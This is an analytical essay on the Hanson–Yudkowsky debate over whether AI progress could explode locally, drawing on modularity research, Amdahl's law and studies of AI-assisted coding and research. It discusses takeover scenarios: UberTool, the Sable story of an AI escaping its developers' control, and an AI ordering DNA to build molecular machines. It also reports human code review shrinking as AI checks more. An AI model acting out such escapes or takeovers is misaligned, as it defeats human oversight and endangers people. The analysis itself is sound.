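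Developers now also build training environments, where models learn particular kinds of work through reinforcement learning. Somebody has to supply these environments with realistic problems and a reliable way to score the answers. Many models use outside tools, such as search engines and calculators, which are modules in the ordinary software sense. A model that learns to use tools in general can use a new one without retraining, but somebody still has to build the tool.

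How well this supports Hanson depends on how much specialised training in one subject improves performance in others. In the reinforcement learning experiments, training on other subjects helped with mathematics and code but did little for logic puzzles and tables. The strength of the support also depends on who does the specialised work. Meta employed large teams to prepare data and check answers. If AI could write the problems, build the environments and check the results, a great deal of detailed work would still be necessary, but it would no longer require so many people.

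Language models therefore don't fit Hanson's or Yudkowsky's original expectations very well. Hanson expected broad ability to need many separately built parts, but one training procedure produced it. Yudkowsky expected algorithmic insights to matter most, but much of the progress came from applying known methods with far more data and computing power.

### Specialised parts inside trained networks

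A neural network may develop specialised parts during training even if nobody designed them. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained small networks on 20 tasks of the kind psychologists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. Groups of units came to specialise in particular processes. Disabling one group impaired the tasks that used it and spared others, a pattern similar to what neurologists see after brain injuries.

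Language models have specialised parts too. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features of text inside seven models and found some neurons that seemed to respond to only one feature, such as whether the text was in French. Many other features were spread over several neurons, each of which also helped represent unrelated things. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 18 models with a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. When they disabled the units it identified, the models became much worse at language. Disabling the same number of random units did much less harm. Similar tests for reasoning and for understanding other people found specialised units in some models but not in others.

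A specialised part can still be useful almost everywhere. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one such part, the induction head, in 2022. When a model reads a token that appeared earlier in the text, an induction head looks up what followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict the same thing again. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, the next "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. This works on novels, code and tables. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to learn from earlier text improves sharply at the same time.

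In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce its answers. One of the parts it uses to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active both in plain sums and when the model worked out the year a journal volume appeared. Some of the parts that handle the idea of opposites worked in English, French and Chinese. Improving such a part should help with any task that uses it.

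The parts can cooperate because they share a workspace, which researchers call the residual stream. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds its own contribution:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list when it reaches layer $l$ and $f_l(x_l)$ is what the layer adds. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 numbers and passes through 96 layers. A later layer can use anything an earlier one added to the list, so the layers are much less encapsulated than Fodor's modules. Training also adjusts all the layers together, which partly solves the problem of getting separate modules to work together. But an engineer who changes one layer by hand may disrupt others that depend on its output.

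Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, whose name suggests a team of specialists. In such a model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them will process each token. The output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of experts that the router chose, $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ produces and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. The main purpose is to save computation. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time.

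These experts mostly don't correspond to human fields of knowledge. Mistral's researchers found that the router sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and a collection of papers from many sciences to the experts in very similar proportions. Its choices followed grammar and layout more closely. For example, the spaces that indent a line of code often went to the same expert. OLMoE, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed more specialisation by subject, but its experts and router were trained together, so nobody can simply replace the biology expert with a better one. Researchers at Meta came closer to Hanson's kind of module in 2024, when they trained copies of a model separately on mathematics, code and encyclopaedia articles, then combined them as experts in one network.

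All this is good evidence that one training procedure can create specialised parts and fit them together, but weaker evidence about how to improve them. Disabling a part shows what depends on it, but most researchers improve a model's abilities by training it further, which changes many parts at once.

### One project against the world

Even if one improvement can raise many abilities, Hanson can still ask why only one project would have it. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood decades early that computers could help people build better computer tools, but his team never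 became radically productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big insights.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's improvements didn't feed back strongly enough. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but no cleverer. An AI that redesigns itself could make itself cleverer, so UberTool is weak evidence about what such an AI could do. It is better evidence against assuming that every cycle of self-improvement will become explosive.

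Hanson also argued that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead of the others if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely to if rivals can copy each other, use common standards or depend on each other's products. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have such different architectures that neither knowledge nor improvements would pass easily between them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers Hanson the clear winner on this point. Most of the field has settled on neural networks, and largely on transformers, so an improvement to one system often works in others. Developers can even combine two image generators that started from the same model by averaging their parameters.

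Companies have become more secretive since then. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 didn't disclose the model's size or architecture. But secrecy hasn't given companies very long leads. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining the method in detail. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method.

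How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the leading project is improving. If its abilities double every year, the lead makes it 26% better than its rivals, but if they double every week, the lead amounts to seventeen doublings and makes it about 131,000 times better. Copying therefore prevents a local explosion only if progress is already fairly slow. Hanson's argument relies on modularity to keep progress slow, and the evidence from language models suggests that modularity slows it less than he thought.

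A reader of Hanson's 2014 argument objected that big changes often come from a new idea rather than from better parts. For example, the American businessman Malcolm McLean transformed world trade by moving goods in standard containers, using ships and lorries that already existed. The example supports Hanson's argument at least as well, because the change was slow and McLean was not the only one to adopt it. His first container ship sailed in 1956, but ports around the world took decades to install the right cranes and companies took decades to agree on standard sizes, and by then everybody was using containers.

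### What Hanson and Yudkowsky have said since 2023

Neither man seems to have given up his main claim. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says he thinks a local explosion would need three things that are each quite rare: a very sudden technical advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But somebody who shared the essay online pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself might produce a sudden advance that was also broad. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

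Hanson still expects very rapid change. In a recap quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that within the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. He expects the growth to be shared, because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy.

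Yudkowsky has changed his mind about how far current methods can go. In a March 2023 podcast interview, he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would become. He conceded this point about scale without accepting Hanson's argument about modules, and GPT-4's ability made him more worried about how little time remained.

It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's argument still requires a sudden jump. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about an AI called Sable. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours, and it works out how to escape their control. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, discusses the story in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She accepts that it was inaccurate to say the book depends on the old fast-takeoff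 scenario, but says its case still requires a radical break between Sable and earlier systems. A defender of the book answers that Sable has the same kinds of ability as its predecessors. The developers have made three technical advances, and large training runs often combine several. On that reading, refuting the original fast-takeoff scenario would not refute the book's warning.

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025), Hanson's own review of the book, hardly discusses modules. He concentrates on the claim that AIs will end up with alien values, and objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who change. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares worry less about changes in human values because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. He and Yudkowsky had disagreed in a similar way about what separates us from chimpanzees.

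## How separate parts slow or speed the improvement of the whole

If a mind has many parts, as Hanson says, the effect of improving one part depends on how that part works with the others. A more powerful engine shortens a drive on an empty motorway but makes almost no difference in a traffic jam. Similarly, one stage of an AI research project can become much faster while the others stay as slow as before.

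### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some of a program's steps have to run one after another. Suppose a job takes an hour, and work that makes up a share $p$ of that hour becomes $s$ times faster. That work now takes $p/s$ hours, the rest still takes $1-p$, and the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

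$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If half of an hour-long job becomes 52 times faster, the whole job becomes 1.96 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast, because the other half would still take 30 minutes.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up of the whole if that share becomes 52 times faster | Speed-up of the whole if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
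| 50% | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 52 | No limit |

Amdahl's law limits how much improving one part can speed up the whole, but that limit rises when the other parts improve. Once one part is very fast, the slow part takes up nearly all the time, so improving the slow part speeds up the whole much more than it would have before. Suppose half the time on a job is spent writing code and the other half checking it. Doubling the speed of checking at the start makes the whole job 33% faster. If writing has already become 52 times faster, doubling the speed of checking makes the job 96% faster. Chollet's 2017 essay treats bottlenecks as a reason to expect no intelligence explosion, but this follows only if some bottleneck can be removed very slowly or not at all.

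An organisation can also do worse than the law predicts. Suppose one team writes code and another team of the same size checks it. If writing becomes 52 times faster and nobody changes jobs, the organisation finishes no more work than before, because the checkers were already busy. To get the 1.96-fold speedup the law predicts, it has to turn nearly all its writers into checkers.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a point like Amdahl's against Bostrom's suggestion that a project could improve its AI by buying more computers. Many algorithms run faster on more processors only after somebody has found a way to divide them up, which could take a long time. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide. But a million copies of a program can't divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step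 depends on the one before.

### Parts that can replace each other

Amdahl's law assumes that every part of the job is necessary, but one ability can sometimes make up for another. A chess program that judges positions badly can still play well if it looks further ahead. When engineers improve only one part of a system, the quality of the whole depends on how far that part can replace the others.

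| How the parts combine | Quality of the whole | Limit if the better part keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other (arithmetic mean) | 50.5 | None |
| Each can partly replace the other (geometric mean) | 10 | None |
| Each can replace the other only a little (harmonic mean) | 1.98 | 2 |
| Neither can replace the other (the lower of the two) | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic mean is Amdahl's law with $p=0.5$ and $s=100$. All four rows come from one formula that economists use for production, in which $a$ and $b$ are the qualities of the two parts:

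$$\left(\tfrac12 a^{\rho}+\tfrac12 b^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The arithmetic mean has $\rho=1$ and the harmonic mean has $\rho=-1$. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the lower of the two values as $\rho$ approaches negative infinity. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily one part replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, improving one part alone can raise the whole only up to a limit.

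So we can't work out how much a mind gains from an improvement in one part just by knowing that it has separate parts. The number of parts also matters. With a thousand equally important parts, a hundredfold improvement in one of them raises the arithmetic mean by 10% but the harmonic mean by only 0.1%. Hanson's argument is strongest if there are many parts and they can't replace each other.

### Bostrom's lagging subsystem

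The *Critique* argues that a mind with many subsystems would improve slowly, because making them work together takes a lot of trial and error. Bostrom uses the example of an AI with two subsystems to argue that such a mind could also start improving suddenly.

Suppose an AI is as capable as the better of its two subsystems. Its collection of specialised tricks scores 100 and never improves, while its general reasoner starts at 1 and doubles every year. The AI's overall score stays at 100 for more than six and a half years, then starts doubling every year. Someone who saw only that score would have no warning of the change.

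The *Critique*'s charge of circularity is fair here, because the AI can double in a day only if its reasoner already does. The charge is weaker if the AI needs all its subsystems. Suppose an AI does 99% of the work of AI research 10,000 times faster than people, who still do the remaining 1%. By Amdahl's law, research is then 99 times faster than it was with people alone. If the AI learns to do the last 1% equally fast, research becomes 10,000 times faster, a further gain of about a hundredfold. This jump is large because the other parts were already far ahead. No part had to improve within days, and the AI might have taken years to learn the last task.

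This version still assumes that an AI can do most research, including any experiments, thousands of times faster than people, and that people's share of the work disappears all at once. If their share fell from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, the speed of research would roughly double each time, and everybody would see it happening. A commenter under the *Critique* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that worse versions of a new technology usually come first. He considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample, partly because a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material. An AI that does the last 1% of research badly would probably come before one that does it well, so a gradual change seems more likely than a jump.

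### Simon's watchmakers

Dividing a system into parts can also make it easier to improve. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained one reason in his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*, using a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he stops to answer the telephone, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. If Hora is interrupted, only the unfinished unit falls apart.

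If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, Tempus needs an average of about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 units, but each takes her only about 10.6 steps, or 1,170 in total. She is about 2,000 times faster, though Simon's rougher calculation gave a figure of 4,000. Simon used the story to explain how evolution could produce complicated organisms in the time available. Engineers benefit in a similar way if a failed experiment on one part doesn't force them to restart the whole design.

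Separate parts also let engineers choose the best version of each. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and engineers make ten versions of each part. The versions vary independently in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten is on average 1.54 points better than a typical version, so engineers who can test the parts separately gain 15.4 points. If they can test only complete machines, they might assemble ten from the same parts and keep the best, for a gain of only 4.9 points. In 2000, the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark used this kind of reasoning to explain why computers improved so quickly after IBM divided its designs into modules in the 1960s. Different companies could then work on disk drives, printers and memory at the same time.

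Later experiments with simulated evolution support Simon's idea. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits and small neural networks to meet changing goals that all combined the same smaller problems. The networks developed separate modules for those problems and could adapt to a new goal within a few generations. In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues showed that modules also evolve when networks are penalized for each connection, and that these networks adapt to new tasks faster than networks evolved without the penalty.

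But Simon's story assumes that the finished units fit together, which is what the *Critique* doubts. A model by James McNerney and colleagues from 2011 shows how much this matters. Each attempt at improvement randomly changes a group of $d$ linked components, and engineers keep the change only if the total cost of the group falls. In the simplest version, the cost of the whole technology after many attempts $m$ is proportional to

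$$m^{-1/d}$$

If every component is independent ($d=1$), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If components are linked in groups of three, it takes eight times as many, and in groups of ten, about a thousand times as many. Having more components is a smaller problem, because ten times as many components need only about ten times as many attempts, and different teams can make those attempts at the same time.

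So the *Critique* is right about a mind whose parts depend heavily on each other, and Simon is right about one whose parts are mostly independent. Neural networks fit neither case well, because their parts depend heavily on each other but training calculates how to adjust them all together instead of trying random changes. Keeping parts separate can also weaken a system. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger when DeepMind merged two of its networks into one.

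### Code and finished software

Software development is a good place to compare how fast a part improves with how fast the whole does, because AI has made writing code much faster and researchers can count what happens afterwards. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had been active a year earlier.

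The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and then submit the result.

| What the researchers counted | Increase from autocomplete | Increase from supervised agents | All three generations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 17.3 times as many |
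| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% | 1.3 times as many |

The combined figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort such as reviewing code and planning a release. The elasticity of substitution that best fits the autocomplete results is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. By their estimates, tripling the amount of code, as autocomplete roughly did, should raise releases by about 9%, and unlimited code would raise them by only about 9.5%. But they call these estimates suggestive,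 because they come from a very simple model with two adjustable numbers and six data points.

Supervised agents did better than this model predicts for agents that only write code, most likely because they also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. The bottleneck therefore moved as the tools improved, and the researchers expect better tools could narrow the gap between code and releases.

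The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles the number of improvements in each one. The researchers also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Most of the extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time for more apps, and the data don't show which.

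### Who checks the code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The number per active developer rose 2.09-fold in ten months. Some of that increase had other, company-wide causes, so the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46-fold. They consider this closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

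The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others by the same developer.

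Human review was a bottleneck, so the company cut it back and let AI do more of the checking. Quality didn't obviously drop, since developers had to reverse about the same share of changes as before. If the company can really do without much of its human review, AI can replace human effort here more easily than an elasticity of 0.25 implies. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many faults, including code that will be hard to maintain.

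Open-source AI research shows a similar but weaker trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

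### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster Claude does an engineer's job. It also depends on how inefficient the program was at the start, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real speed-up in training. Experts have already done a lot of work on the program that trains a leading model, so it probably has much less room to improve.

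Anthropic's broader measures show smaller gains. Its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also thinks the fourfold gain its research staff reported in a March 2026 poll is somewhat too high. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

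These results are consistent with Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck, but they don't prove that the law explains the difference, because some value of $p$ fits any overall speed-up between 1 and 52. Testing the law would require a separate measurement of how much research time goes on the work that became faster. The example with $p=0.5$ is only an illustration.

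### Experiments and computing power

An AI researcher who writes code instantly still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for one experiment a day, and its AI proposes fifty a day where its staff used to propose one. The laboratory gains only by choosing better experiments. If the value of an experiment follows a bell curve, the best of fifty is about 2.2 standard deviations better than average, but choosing at random would gain nothing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this when they say that research effort doesn't increase in proportion to the amount of code.

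AI models still have difficulty choosing what to do next in research, but they are improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and had Claude models propose the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of the work, rated the best model's proposal above the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments where the human could have done better. On another 127 moments where the human's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

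Anthropic also gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between a model trained under weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The method also worked less well on full-sized models, so large experiments were still needed after the quick success in small ones.

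The *Critique* argues that experiments are a bottleneck mainly because new technologies need tests on physical systems, which a faster mind can't speed up. It says simulations can't replace most of these tests because they would take too much computation. A reader responded with a scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, gets proteins back by post and has advanced molecular machines a few days later. The author replied that the AI would get only a small amount of protein and would need time to build its own laboratory to make more. The scenario also assumes that the AI's designs work almost without testing, which is the point in dispute.

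This argument is weaker for AI software, because its experiments run on computers and engineers can shorten them by using smaller models, stopping bad runs early or writing more efficient code. The argument is stronger if the next improvement needs a new kind of chip, since a factory takes months to make the first samples and a design mistake can mean making them again.
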